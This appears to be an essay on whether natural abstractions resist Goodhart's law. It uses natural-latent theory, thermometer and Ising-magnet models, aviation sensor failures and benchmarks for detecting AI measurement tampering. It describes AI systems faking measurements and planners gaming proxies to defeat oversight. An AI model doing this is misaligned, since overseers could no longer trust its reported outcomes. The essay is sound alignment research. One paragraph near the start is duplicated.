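# Would natural abstractions resist Goodhart's law better than arbitrary learned features?

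## Natural latents, Goodhart's law and the question that joins them

A natural abstraction is a high-level concept that a wide range of learners would form from the same world, because the information in it recurs across many parts of that world. "Tree" and the temperature of a room are plausible examples. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, is the tendency of a statistical regularity to collapse once somebody uses it to control something. When people push a measure up, it stops tracking the thing they wanted.

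The two ideas meet in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. A system that searches for ways to achieve a goal needs the goal in a form it can compute. That form is nearly always a proxy, which the system optimizes in place of the target, the quantity people wanted. Some researchers hope that a proxy will track the target better under a strong search if it is a natural abstraction.

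Suppose a neural network trained on ordinary images and text has an internal feature that responds to diamonds, and an engineer builds a planner that looks for actions that drive this feature as high as possible. The planner might fill a vault with diamonds, but it might also fill the vault with cut glass, or find a pattern of light that activates the feature more strongly than any gemstone does. Similarly, a planner given a learned concept of "healthy" could make patients well, or it could find a drug that brings their blood tests back to normal for the week of the test. Would it be safer to give the planner a concept of diamond that a hundred separately trained networks would also have formed than an idiosyncratic feature, one that appears in a single model and not in others trained on comparable data?

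If natural abstractions do resist Goodhart's law better, that would be very useful in practice, because engineers can check whether learners agree before they run a search. Engineers often discover exploitable errors, the cases a search can reach where the proxy is high and the target is not, only after a search has found them.

### A model's own concept as its goal

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has contributed most to this hope. His 2020 essay "Alignment By Default" describes how a system that learns to predict the world might also learn the concept of human values, so that modest further training could tie its behaviour to that concept. Whether human values are a natural abstraction is contested.

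Two years later, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) developed the idea more deliberately under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that natural abstractions exist and that a capable system contains a general-purpose search process with a replaceable goal. It also assumes very good interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a network. Engineers would use them to find the search process and the system's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as human values, the user's intention or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). They would then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

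Wentworth thought the network might not already represent the target, in which case engineers would have to express it in terms of the system's own concepts. He guessed that this would be easier for "user intention" than for "human values". He worried more that the scheme did not seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Someone must still pick the right target, and he thought that with a powerful enough searcher, a slightly wrong one would be catastrophic. This is the problem Goodhart's law describes, and it is not obvious that choosing a natural concept as the target solves it.

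Critics in the comments doubted the assumption about search. One pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win would not help someone who wanted to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth thought that general methods exist for producing shortcuts for many goals, for instance by first solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. This dispute is about whether a search can take on a new goal, which is a separate question from what happens once the search is optimizing for it.

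The main argument on that matter comes from another essay, Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), which denies that every proxy must eventually fail. Its example comes from security engineering, where designers of an electronic device worry that it leaks secrets by radio. If they ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever eavesdropper may still recover something from subtler statistics. If they ensure zero mutual information, meaning that neither signal carries any information about the other, even a clever eavesdropper can recover nothing. Wentworth calls such a formulation a "True Name", meaning that it keeps working as intended however hard anyone optimizes against it.

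One reader objected that nobody can confirm exactly zero mutual information from a finite sample. Another described a case in which neither a device's radio signal nor its electricity use alone carries any information about the secret key, but the two together reveal it. The second objection seems to me more serious for natural concepts, since a condition that holds between two parts of the world may fail once a third is included.

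One reader objected that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is exactly zero. Another described a device whose radio signal and electricity use each carry no information about its secret key, but together reveal it. The second objection is more troubling for natural concepts, because a condition that holds between two parts of the world may fail when a third is included.

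Wentworth gets from True Names to natural abstractions by treating Goodhart's law as a failure of generalization, in which optimization pushes the world into unfamiliar territory where the proxy no longer holds. A True Name does generalize, so it should appear in many places, and a researcher should be able to extract the same one from many different instances. This is a good reason to look for robust concepts among widespread ones. But it doesn't follow that widespread concepts are robust, which is what the hope that natural abstractions resist Goodhart's law depends on.

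### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, separates two claims that people often treat as one, though a scientist could accept either and reject the other. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that functions of redundantly encoded information describe those abstractions well.

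The argument for universality starts from the fact that no learner can track everything. A mouse fleeing a cat tracks the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because noise washes out such details before they could affect the mouse. Animals with other aims would keep roughly the same summary of the cat. The reviewers illustrate redundancy with a rotating gear. Anyone can estimate its rotational speed from any small patch of metal, but not the velocity of an atom far from that patch. The reviewers also caution that redundancy alone does not pick out the natural abstractions, because any patch also yields an arbitrary mixture of the gear's speed and temperature, which nobody would call a natural concept.

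*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states the redundancy idea more precisely. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Alice wants to know when her latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

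In their worked example, an experimenter named Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. With tails coded as 0 and heads as 1, the median is the face that came up more often.

A variable Λ satisfies the mediation condition if the parts of the world are independent of one another given its value:

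P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The coin's bias does this exactly. If you don't know the bias, 900 heads in the first batch are strong evidence that the second will also have many heads, but once you know the bias, the first batch adds no evidence about the second.

A variable Λ′ satisfies the redundancy condition if each part alone is enough to work it out, nearly exactly:

H(Λ′ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε

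Here H(Λ′ | X₁) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. The median almost satisfies this, because unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches have the same majority and either one reveals it. But the median does not satisfy mediation. Even if we know that heads won, the bias could be 0.6 or 0.95, so the first batch still helps to predict the second.

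A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent. Similarly, the bias of a die is approximately a natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500. Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. X₁ and X₂ have an exact one only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two variables are independent given that common value.

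### The theorem and its conditions

The central result is that if Λ satisfies mediation over some parts of the world and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′.

The proof idea has two halves. Mediation means that information common to X₁ and X₂ has to pass through Λ. Redundancy means that the value of Λ′ is present in X₁ and also in X₂, so it is common information, and it too has to pass through Λ. With approximate conditions the same reasoning gives a bound:

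H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, and ε_red is the redundancy error. The factor of two appears because the argument uses redundancy once for each part.

In Carol's experiment ε_med is zero. She reads the first median off the first batch without error, and reading it off the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell check this figure with a rough calculation. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the majority is in serious doubt only for coins that close to fair. Those coins make up about 6% of the possibilities and contribute about one bit each, which averages to about 0.06 bits. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Because one of the two redundancy errors is zero here, a more careful calculation halves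 the bound to 0.058 bits.

As a corollary, if Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other, so they are the same concept up to translation. Natural latents are also the only variables that give Alice her guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either one trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each one separately, which is the redundancy condition.

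Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these facts should make learners converge. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits a system with limited bandwidth, and the largest variable that is redundant, which suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. They offer this as intuition and do not prove it.

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which is a strong assumption for a person and a far better-informed machine. Bob's latent must also account for all of the interaction between the parts, and the two must agree on how to divide the world into parts. Lang, Chan and Jenner had already found that the earlier definitions depend on this division. They imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. Describing the same system by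 its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles removes the redundancy, and physicists use both descriptions.

They also pointed out that information theory ignores how much computation a task takes, a difficulty that still applies. A cryptographic one-way function scrambles a message without losing any information, so the scrambled version determines the original, but nobody can recover it in practice. In the same way, Bob's latent could determine Alice's even though no feasible procedure translates between them.

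The theorem does not involve optimization. Alice and Bob observe the world, and neither tries to drive Λ to an extreme. Even if their concepts translated perfectly into each other, both could be bad goals, because anything that wrongly satisfied Alice's concept would also wrongly satisfy Bob's.

### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In their simplest set-up, a regulator cannot act on the goal G directly, so she keeps the states in which a metric M is above some threshold. Raising the threshold is one way of optimizing harder. They distinguish four effects. Most of the basketball examples below, in which height stands in for skill, come from *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research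 Institute's (MIRI) announcement of the work.

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus noise, and selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. Height does help, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6'3".
- Extremal: very high values of the metric occur in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
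- Causal: somebody intervenes on the metric by a route that does not pass through the goal. A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the choice of metric. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The regressional effect is unavoidable with an inexact metric, but it is mild. Suppose the metric is the sum of the goal and independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The expected goal is then half the metric at every level, so selecting for a higher metric still raises the goal on average, but by half as much.

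Extremal effects can do much more damage, and Manheim and Garrabrant trace them to two sources. One is an insufficient model, in which someone fits a simple curve to the observed range and omits terms that grow large beyond it. The other is a change of regime. For example, an instrument may read wind speed correctly up to its design tolerance but too low above it, so even a perfectly learned relationship between readings and wind damage stops applying. Physical systems can also change regime, and a variable that meets the conditions for a natural latent in ordinary cases may then no longer meet them.

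Causal effects can make a proxy fail even when there is no uncertainty. For example, a planner who uses a correct map of wind speeds to site many windmills will alter the wind. In adversarial cases, another agent can use any of these mechanisms. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

### Average error and worst error

In the comments under *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argued that approximation is harmless so long as it generalizes. If a proxy is within ε of the true goal everywhere, someone who maximizes the proxy loses at most 2ε, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Goodhart problems therefore require a proxy that is far off in at least some places.

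The errors in the natural-latent theorem differ because they are entropies, which average over ordinary cases, so a small value can hide a large error in a rare case. Carol's 0.058 bits come almost entirely from coins that are close to fair. For an exactly fair coin, the majority in the second batch gives no information about the majority in the first. A search that happened to favour such coins would concentrate on cases where the redundancy condition fails.

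How much this matters depends on optimization pressure, which is how far a search moves away from ordinary cases. One measure is the fraction of cases the search keeps. Another is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For plain selection, each measure determines the other. Keeping the top fraction p of cases gives a divergence of log₂(1/p) bits, so keeping one case in a thousand gives about 10 bits.

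If an error averages ε over ordinary cases, its average over the fraction p of cases that are kept can be as high as ε/p. With ε at 0.058 bits, keeping one case in seventeen raises this bound to about one bit, which is total uncertainty for a quantity with two possible values. This is the worst case, and a search that doesn't favour the bad cases will do far better. But a strong search on a proxy tends to find the cases where the proxy is too high, so a guarantee on the average error gives little protection unless something else limits the worst error.

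### Three kinds of redundancy

Redundancy might be the thing that limits it, but the word covers three different situations. The concept of "healthy" shows the difference.

Information about a person's health shows up in many places. Serious illness alters blood, gait, sleep and appetite, and a doctor can learn something from any of them. The hope is that a quantity with such widespread effects is hard to fake. A planner that has to remove every sign of illness may find that curing the patient is the easiest way to do it. This argument assumes that the proxy depends on all those signs. If the score depends on one blood test, the planner can change the test result and ignore the rest of the body.

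Redundancy across learners, or convergence, means that separately trained models end up with similar features or representations. The hope is that these models capture the same truth but make different errors, so a concept they share should contain fewer exploitable errors than a feature specific to one model. If that is right, an input that fools one model should not transfer, meaning it should not fool another. The assumption about errors is the weak point, because models trained on the same hospital records can share the mistakes in those records, and their agreement would then be evidence of a common flaw.

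The remaining kind concerns the readout, the rule that turns measurements or a network's activations into a value for the concept. Each source the readout uses, such as a sensor or a patch of an image, is a channel. A health score might combine thirty laboratory tests. The hope is that errors in different channels cancel, and that anyone who wants to move the score has to corrupt many channels at once. This works only if the channels fail separately and no single channel can swing the total. Thirty tests on the same blood sample count as one channel if the sample is contaminated, because the contamination can affect them all.

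Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition is about parts of the world, and their theorem connects it to learners under the assumptions already given. Neither guarantees anything about the channels that carry a concept to the planner. Those depend on how an engineer or a training process builds the readout, so a concept that is recoverable from every part of the world can still reach the planner through only one channel.

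## Reading a temperature from many thermometers

The temperature of a gas near equilibrium is a nearly ideal example of redundancy in the world. Wentworth and Lorell extend the example to a gas that exchanges heat with its surroundings or sits under a moving piston. An observer can then work out the temperature, pressure and density of the other chunks from one chunk, so the natural latent consists of all three quantities. The latent covers only chunks at the same moment, because heating or compressing the gas changes these quantities.

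Suppose an engineer hangs nine thermometers in a tank of gas and has a planner make the temperature reading as high as possible. The engineer wants hot gas, but the planner optimizes the reading. It can heat the gas, which warms every chunk and raises the reading on every thermometer. Or it can corrupt channels, making thermometers read high while the gas stays as it was. Warming only the gas next to one thermometer also counts as corrupting a channel. That thermometer correctly measures its own surroundings, but the tank is no longer near equilibrium, so one chunk no longer represents the rest.

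Which of these the planner does depends on how the engineer turns nine readings into one, and on what each route costs.

### One thermometer, the mean and the median

Say the gas is at 20 degrees and the thermometers read 19.6, 19.7, 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4. The differences are ordinary noise. The planner raises the first thermometer's reading by 90 degrees, to 109.6.

If the engineer reads only that thermometer, the readout rises by 90 degrees. If she takes the mean of all nine, it rises by 10, from 20 to 30. If she takes the median, the middle value once the readings are in order, it rises from 20.0 to 20.1, a change indistinguishable from noise. The gas is equally redundant in all three cases, but that redundancy protects the readout only if the readout uses it.

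The mean makes poor use of this redundancy. It divides an error in one reading by nine but doesn't limit the error's size, so raising one reading by 900 degrees raises the mean by 100. A physical limit on the instruments would help. If the scale stops at 120 degrees, one corrupted thermometer can raise the mean by at most about 11 degrees, so a planner that needs to raise it by 30 degrees has to corrupt three.

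If the planner has corrupted four thermometers or fewer, the median cannot rise above the highest uncorrupted reading, here 20.4, however far the corrupted ones go. Once a fifth is corrupted, the middle value is a corrupted reading and can be anything. An estimate's breakdown point is the share of readings that can be corrupted before the estimate can be pushed arbitrarily far. It is about half for the median and zero for the mean.

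This protection has drawbacks. When the noise is normally distributed and there are many thermometers, the median's typical error is about 25% larger than the mean's. The median would also miss a real fire in one corner of the tank. The highest reading is better for detecting fires, but it is the worst possible choice against a planner that pushes readings up.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a readout with only one channel. The aircraft had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and an automatic system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when this angle was too high. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) recounts that MCAS took its input from only one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed and gave falsely high readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, and the second sensor gave no protection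 because MCAS was not using it.

Using both sensors could have meant either of two rules, which *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) distinguishes. A system that acts when either sensor shows an excessive angle is less likely to miss a real stall, while one that acts only when both do is less likely to act on a false alarm. To choose between the rules, the engineers have to decide which failure they want to prevent.

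The engineer needs to prevent falsely high readings of the tank's temperature, so they could use the lowest of the nine readings instead of the median. The planner would then have to corrupt all nine thermometers to raise the result. But a single thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would hide any amount of real heating.

### The price of a false reading

A simple cost model shows when redundancy is enough. It is only an illustration, and the prices are invented. Let c be the price of corrupting one thermometer. Let C be the price of corrupting a common cause, meaning something that moves all the readings together, such as a calibration they share. Let R be the price of really heating the gas by as much as the planner needs. To raise the median of n thermometers, where n is odd, the planner must either corrupt a majority of them or pay for the common cause. A false reading therefore costs

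min(C, c × (n + 1)/2)

and a planner that takes the cheapest route heats the gas only if R is lower than this. The table uses c = 1 and R = 4.

| Thermometers | Majority | Cheapest false reading if C = 6 | Cheapest false reading if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 101 | 51 | 6 | 3 |

With three thermometers and C = 6, a false reading takes 2 units of effort and heating the gas takes 4, so the planner corrupts two thermometers. With seven, both take 4. With nine, a false reading takes 5, so the planner heats the gas. With eleven, a false reading takes 6, and adding more thermometers changes nothing because the planner can always use the common cause for 6. If the common cause takes only 3, no number of thermometers is enough to make the planner heat the gas.

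In the same model, shifting the mean costs 1 at any n, provided a corrupted thermometer can show any number. If the readout is the lowest reading, the cost is c × n, up to the same ceiling C, so five thermometers protect as well as nine do under the median.

A common cause can also affect only some of the thermometers. Suppose the nine thermometers run on three electrical circuits, three to a circuit, and corrupting a circuit takes one unit of effort. The planner can then control six thermometers by corrupting two circuits, which takes two units of effort, so the nine thermometers protect the engineer only as well as three independent ones would.

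R is the only effort term in the model that depends on how large a temperature rise the planner needs. Each extra degree takes roughly the same amount of heat, so if a rise of 10 degrees takes 4 units of effort, a rise of 20 takes about 8. The effort needed to corrupt a thermometer hardly changes with the number it has to show. The tank with nine thermometers and C = 6 is therefore safe when the planner needs 10 degrees and unsafe when it needs 20, and adding thermometers won't help, because 8 is above C. This feature of the model probably carries over to real proxies better than the numbers do. As optimization pressure grows, actually reaching the target takes more effort, while many ways of faking it take the same effort as before.

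The engineer can respond by raising C or by lowering R with a better heater. Picturing redundancy as a wall of sensors tends to leave out the second option. Either way, real heating has to take less effort than every way of faking the readings, including those she hasn't thought of, because C is the effort required by the easiest shared cause that exists, whether or not she knows about it. However, a real search may overlook an easy way to fake the readings, so a system that fails in the model could work for a long time in practice.

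### Ice in the airspeed probes

Aircraft measure their airspeed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that compare the pressure of the oncoming air with that of the surrounding air. An airliner carries several. According to *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), a paper on detecting faults in these sensors, most accidents involving airspeed readings happened because ice or rain clogged a Pitot tube. Since all the probes fly through the same cloud, ice can clog several of them at once.

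Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) quotes the official French investigation, which concluded that ice crystals had probably obstructed the probes. At 2:10:05 the speed indications were incorrect and some automatic systems, including the autopilot, disconnected. The two copilots did not control the flight path. The captain rejoined them a minute and a half later, when the aircraft had already stalled, and it hit the sea at 2:14:28.

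The ice made the probes disagree rather than agree on a false speed. The investigators described a temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018) reconstructs the accident in formal logic, and also begins with inconsistent airspeed indicators, followed by a dangerous input from the pilot. Having several probes therefore made the fault detectable, but the crew could no longer tell from the readings how fast they were flying.

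The cost model assumes that a common cause moves every reading by the same amount, but this evidence suggests that real ones can move readings by different amounts. That is somewhat reassuring, because the disagreement makes the failure visible. But the ice was not the result of a search for high readings. Such a search keeps the cases where the readings come out high and, if the readout requires agreement, where they also agree. Failures found by a planner will therefore probably show fewer inconsistencies than failures caused by the weather.

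For problems of this kind, *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* recommends integrating as much different information as possible, rather than just replicating the sensors an aircraft already has. In the model, a tenth thermometer of the same make adds to n, while a different kind of instrument may raise C. A speed estimate from satellite positioning is less exact because it leaves out the wind, but ice in the probes does not affect it.

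### When every measurement says yes

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents an early empirical version of the problem for language models. It considers an AI system whose overseers cannot observe the outcome they want and rely on several measurements of it. The paper uses the term "measurement tampering" for cases where the system manipulates the measurements to make the outcome look good without achieving it.

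Each of the four datasets has a trusted part, in which all the measurements match the truth, and a wider untrusted part, in which they may not. Every measurement is good in both real and fake positives, but the outcome is good only in real positives. The task is to tell the two apart without true labels from the untrusted part, starting from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements.

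| Dataset | The outcome | The measurements | Training examples | Share of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" object in a list | Three properties of the list | 25,000 in each of eight variants | 8% |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find from three enquiries, as predicted by GPT-4 | 3,825 | 13% |
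| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of its test cases | 113,560 | About 5% |

Every measurement in a fake positive is good, so any way of combining the readings, including the mean, the median and the strictest possible rule, gives the same answer as for a real positive. Instead, a detector has to use the description of what happened and what the language model has inferred from it.

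Roger and colleagues thought this might be feasible because tampering is hard to do perfectly. If someone interferes with only one of two cameras, the footage is inconsistent. For their most successful technique, they took a model that predicts measurements and trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagreed. They then applied the probe to cases in which all the measurements were good, hoping that complete tampering would look like partial tampering in the model's activations.

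They scored each detector by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper's discussion says these techniques almost matched a probe trained on the true labels, but its results section says they did not come close. On the stories, the probe for disagreement did best but was still well short of perfect. Some detectors trained only on trusted cases scored below 0.5 there, meaning they tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. The probe also beat the baselines on text properties, but by a smaller margin. Nothing beat the baselines on function correctness.

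In the last two datasets, a failed attempt at tampering leaves no strong evidence, because measurements can also disagree for innocent reasons, as when an honest but buggy program passes four tests out of five. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether this explains the poor results or whether the techniques have a more general problem. The measurements were also much harder to predict in those two datasets.

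Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, returned to the diamond and story tasks with a method that ignores the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers on the trusted cases, where "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are good" always coincide, and pushes them to disagree confidently about the unlabelled cases on which they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier learns the outcome and the other learns the measurements. Because a good outcome almost always comes with good measurements, the outcome classifier should be the one that answers "no" when they disagree, so the method keeps that one.

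This method explicitly relies on natural abstractions. Its training favours boundaries that run through sparsely populated regions of the network's representation space, and Daniels and colleagues cite the natural abstractions hypothesis to support their assumption that human concepts have such boundaries. The method came within 0.01 of the disagreement probe on the diamonds and clearly beat the baselines on the stories, but the probe scored higher on both. These results are modest evidence that a network can represent an outcome separately from its measurements, and that a method can find the outcome concept without being told which cases are fake. Daniels and colleagues warn that two classifiers may also learn to disagree about some unrelated feature.

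They also reran the probe and got 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with earlier scores of 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that random initialization and data order explain the difference, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly. Because the same technique's score on the stories can differ by 0.10 between two papers, small gaps between techniques there don't mean much.

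This approach requires several good measurements, which are easier to get for some goals than for others. Roger and colleagues use a power plant as a favourable example, because overseers can check concrete, short-term results such as whether it generates electricity. They are less hopeful about AI alignment research, where people might recognize success only once they have a full solution. Each part of a gas can provide a separate reading of its temperature, but nobody has found a comparable set of measurements for how promising a research idea is.

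The more serious gap for the question of Goodhart's law is that Roger and colleagues wrote their fake positives into fixed datasets and applied no optimization pressure against the detectors. Daniels and colleagues used the same kind of data. Detection scores on such data show how well a detector recognizes fakes that somebody else made, not how well it holds up when a planner is rewarded for getting past it. Roger and colleagues expected that rewarding a system for consistent measurements would discourage inconsistent ones, so training could yield many complete fakes and very few of the half-failed attempts their best probe learns from.

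## A magnet that changes phase

In the tank of gas, the planner's easiest tricks corrupted the thermometers and left most of the gas alone. But a planner with enough control can also change the gas until it no longer has a single temperature to measure. Heating one corner does this to a small degree. The Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet that physicists use to study sudden changes in materials, gives a sharper example. Wentworth and Lorell use it to show that a variable can be a natural latent under some conditions but not others.

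### Two regimes of one grid

The model is a large square grid with a tiny magnet on each square, pointing either up or down. Neighbouring magnets pull each other into line, while heat flips magnets at random. Quanta Magazine calls this a struggle that captures a huge variety of real systems. A single number K, the strength of the pull relative to the heat, sets the balance. If A is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree and D is the number that disagree, the probability of any arrangement is proportional to

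exp(K × (A − D))

When K is 0, every magnet is an independent coin flip. When K is 0.3, a magnet whose four neighbours all point up is 11 times as likely to point up as down. When K is 0.5, it is 55 times as likely.

Those local odds change smoothly with K, but the behaviour of the whole grid changes abruptly. In the physicist Lars Onsager's exact 1944 solution of the model, the change happens at a K of about 0.441.

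Below that value, in the disordered regime, the influence of one magnet on another dies out with distance. At K = 0.3, the correlation between two magnets in the same row falls to about a third of its value with every additional 1.6 squares between them, so magnets 20 squares apart are practically independent. Above the critical value, in the ordered regime, the influence reaches across the whole grid. At K = 0.5, about 96% of the magnets point the same way, called the consensus direction. Two magnets at opposite ends of the grid agree about 92% of the time, and the majorities of two large blocks almost always agree.

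In the ordered regime, the consensus direction is a natural latent over large, well-separated blocks of magnets. An observer can work it out from any one block (redundancy), and once they know it, the details of one block barely help them predict another (mediation). The blocks have to be large because a single magnet isn't enough to work out the consensus direction reliably, and far apart because neighbouring magnets affect one another in ways that the consensus direction doesn't explain.

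In the disordered regime, distant blocks are already independent, so a latent has nothing to explain and the natural latent is empty. The grid still has a majority direction, but it arises by chance from many small fluctuations, and a block containing 1% of the grid agrees with it only about 53% of the time.

A latent's value can change without a phase change, as when the consensus direction goes from up to down. Wentworth and Lorell point out that at the phase change, a different variable becomes the natural latent, so an observer has to compute a different function of a block to find it. They treat this switch as the defining feature of phase changes in general.

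### Getting the reading by heating the grid

Suppose an engineer wants the whole grid to point up, and her readout is the majority direction in one corner block. She has only worked with cold grids, where K is 0.5 and the corner almost always points the same way as the rest. The grid currently points down, and she asks a planner to change the readout to "up".

The planner can flip the whole grid with a strong magnetic field, which is what she wants. It can also heat the grid until K is 0.3, so that the corner's majority fluctuates between up and down, and stop as soon as the majority is up. If it checks at well-spaced times, it needs two checks on average. The readout is then "up", but a distant block agrees with it only about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The readout is unaltered and still reports the corner's majority correctly, but that majority no longer carries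 information about the rest of the grid.

Adding blocks helps less in a hot grid than in a cold one. The majority vote of nine blocks is still up half the time when the grid is hot. If the engineer requires all nine to be up, each look has a 1 in 512 chance of success, so a patient planner succeeds after about 512 looks. Heat affects every block, like the common cause in the thermometer model, but it makes the readings independent instead of moving them together.

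The engineer could defend against this, because a hot block looks different from a cold one. In a cold block, about 96% of the magnets point the same way. In a hot block of 100 by 100 magnets, the split is usually within three percentage points of even. Her readout recorded only the direction of the majority. If it had also recorded the size, it would have shown that the grid had left the regime in which the direction means anything. But to use that evidence, she has to know that the regime can change and what the change looks like from inside a single block.

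Even a cold grid can break the link if it is far from equilibrium. A grid that cools quickly can settle into large patches that point opposite ways, so the corner has a clear majority that is wrong about the rest. Wentworth and Lorell attach a similar condition to their gas examples, which assume a gas near equilibrium. They also give several cases in which an ordinary change to a system changes its natural latents:

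- If a gas in a piston cools until it solidifies, temperature and pressure are presumably no longer the natural latent over its parts. The position and orientation of the solid take over, because each small piece reveals where the whole object is.
- If two pistons containing different gases push against each other, they share a pressure but may have different temperatures, so only the pressure is natural across both. If the pistons are in thermal contact instead, the temperature becomes natural across the two.
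- Minivans and pickup trucks form two distinct clusters of vehicles, but manufacturers could build enough vehicles of intermediate kinds to change what clusters there are.

Wentworth and Lorell use the vehicles to argue that social categories can be natural, because people can change the clusters only by changing things in the world, not by looking at the same vehicles differently. This is a fair reply to the charge that such categories are arbitrary, but it is less reassuring about optimization, since a planner's job is to change things in the world.

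*Certifying Learned Variables* (2026), a philosophical paper on variables that machine learning discovers in physics, reaches a similarly limited conclusion. A neural network that sees only arrangements of the Ising model can recover a standard rule for summarizing blocks of magnets. The paper argues that scientists can certify this learned summary, but only for "bounded, domain-relative projection", meaning predictions within a stated range. A learned variable called softness, used for liquids that are turning into glass, does not yet qualify even for that. Agreement between a network and a physics textbook is good evidence for the range in which both apply, and the hot corner block shows why that range needs to be identified.

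### How selection raises the rate of disagreement

The heated grid is an example of extremal Goodhart caused by a change of regime. The natural-latent conditions allow this failure because they limit only the average error over ordinary cases.

Take any two readouts of the same concept and let p be the probability that they disagree in an ordinary case. A search keeps a fraction q of the cases. Then

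P(disagree | kept) = P(disagree and kept) / P(kept)

≤ P(disagree) / P(kept) = p / q

The inequality holds because cases that are both kept and in disagreement can't be more common than disagreements overall. The bound is exact when the search keeps every disagreement. If q is no larger than p, the search may keep only disagreements.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the engineer's grids is hot and the rest are cold. Half the hot grids show a split, so two distant blocks disagree in one grid in 2,000, ignoring the tiny rate of disagreement in cold grids. By the usual standards, the consensus direction is an excellent natural latent here, with a redundancy error of about a thousandth of a bit. But a search that keeps one grid in 1,000 can keep exactly the hot ones, and the blocks then disagree half the time. A search that keeps one in 2,000 can keep exactly the grids where the blocks disagree.

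For Carol's coin, the two readouts are the medians of her two batches of 1,000 flips, and p has a neat approximate value. The medians differ when one batch has more than 50% heads and the other has less, so the 50% mark has to lie between the two shares. For a nearly fair coin, each share has a standard deviation of 0.0158, so two shares lie 0.018 apart on average. Carol considers every bias equally likely, and the chance that the 50% mark falls inside the gap is therefore also about 0.018. For batches of n flips the formula is

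p ≈ 1 / √(πn)

which gives 1/56 when n is 1,000. Keeping one experiment in 56 can therefore exhaust the guarantee completely. Keeping one in 28 can already reduce the agreement between the medians to that of two unrelated coins.

By the same formula, extra data helps slowly. Four times as many flips halve p, so the search can be only twice as selective before the bound reaches the same level. With 100,000 flips per batch, the bound stops guaranteeing anything once the search selects one case in 560.

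### Searches that find the disagreements and searches that don't

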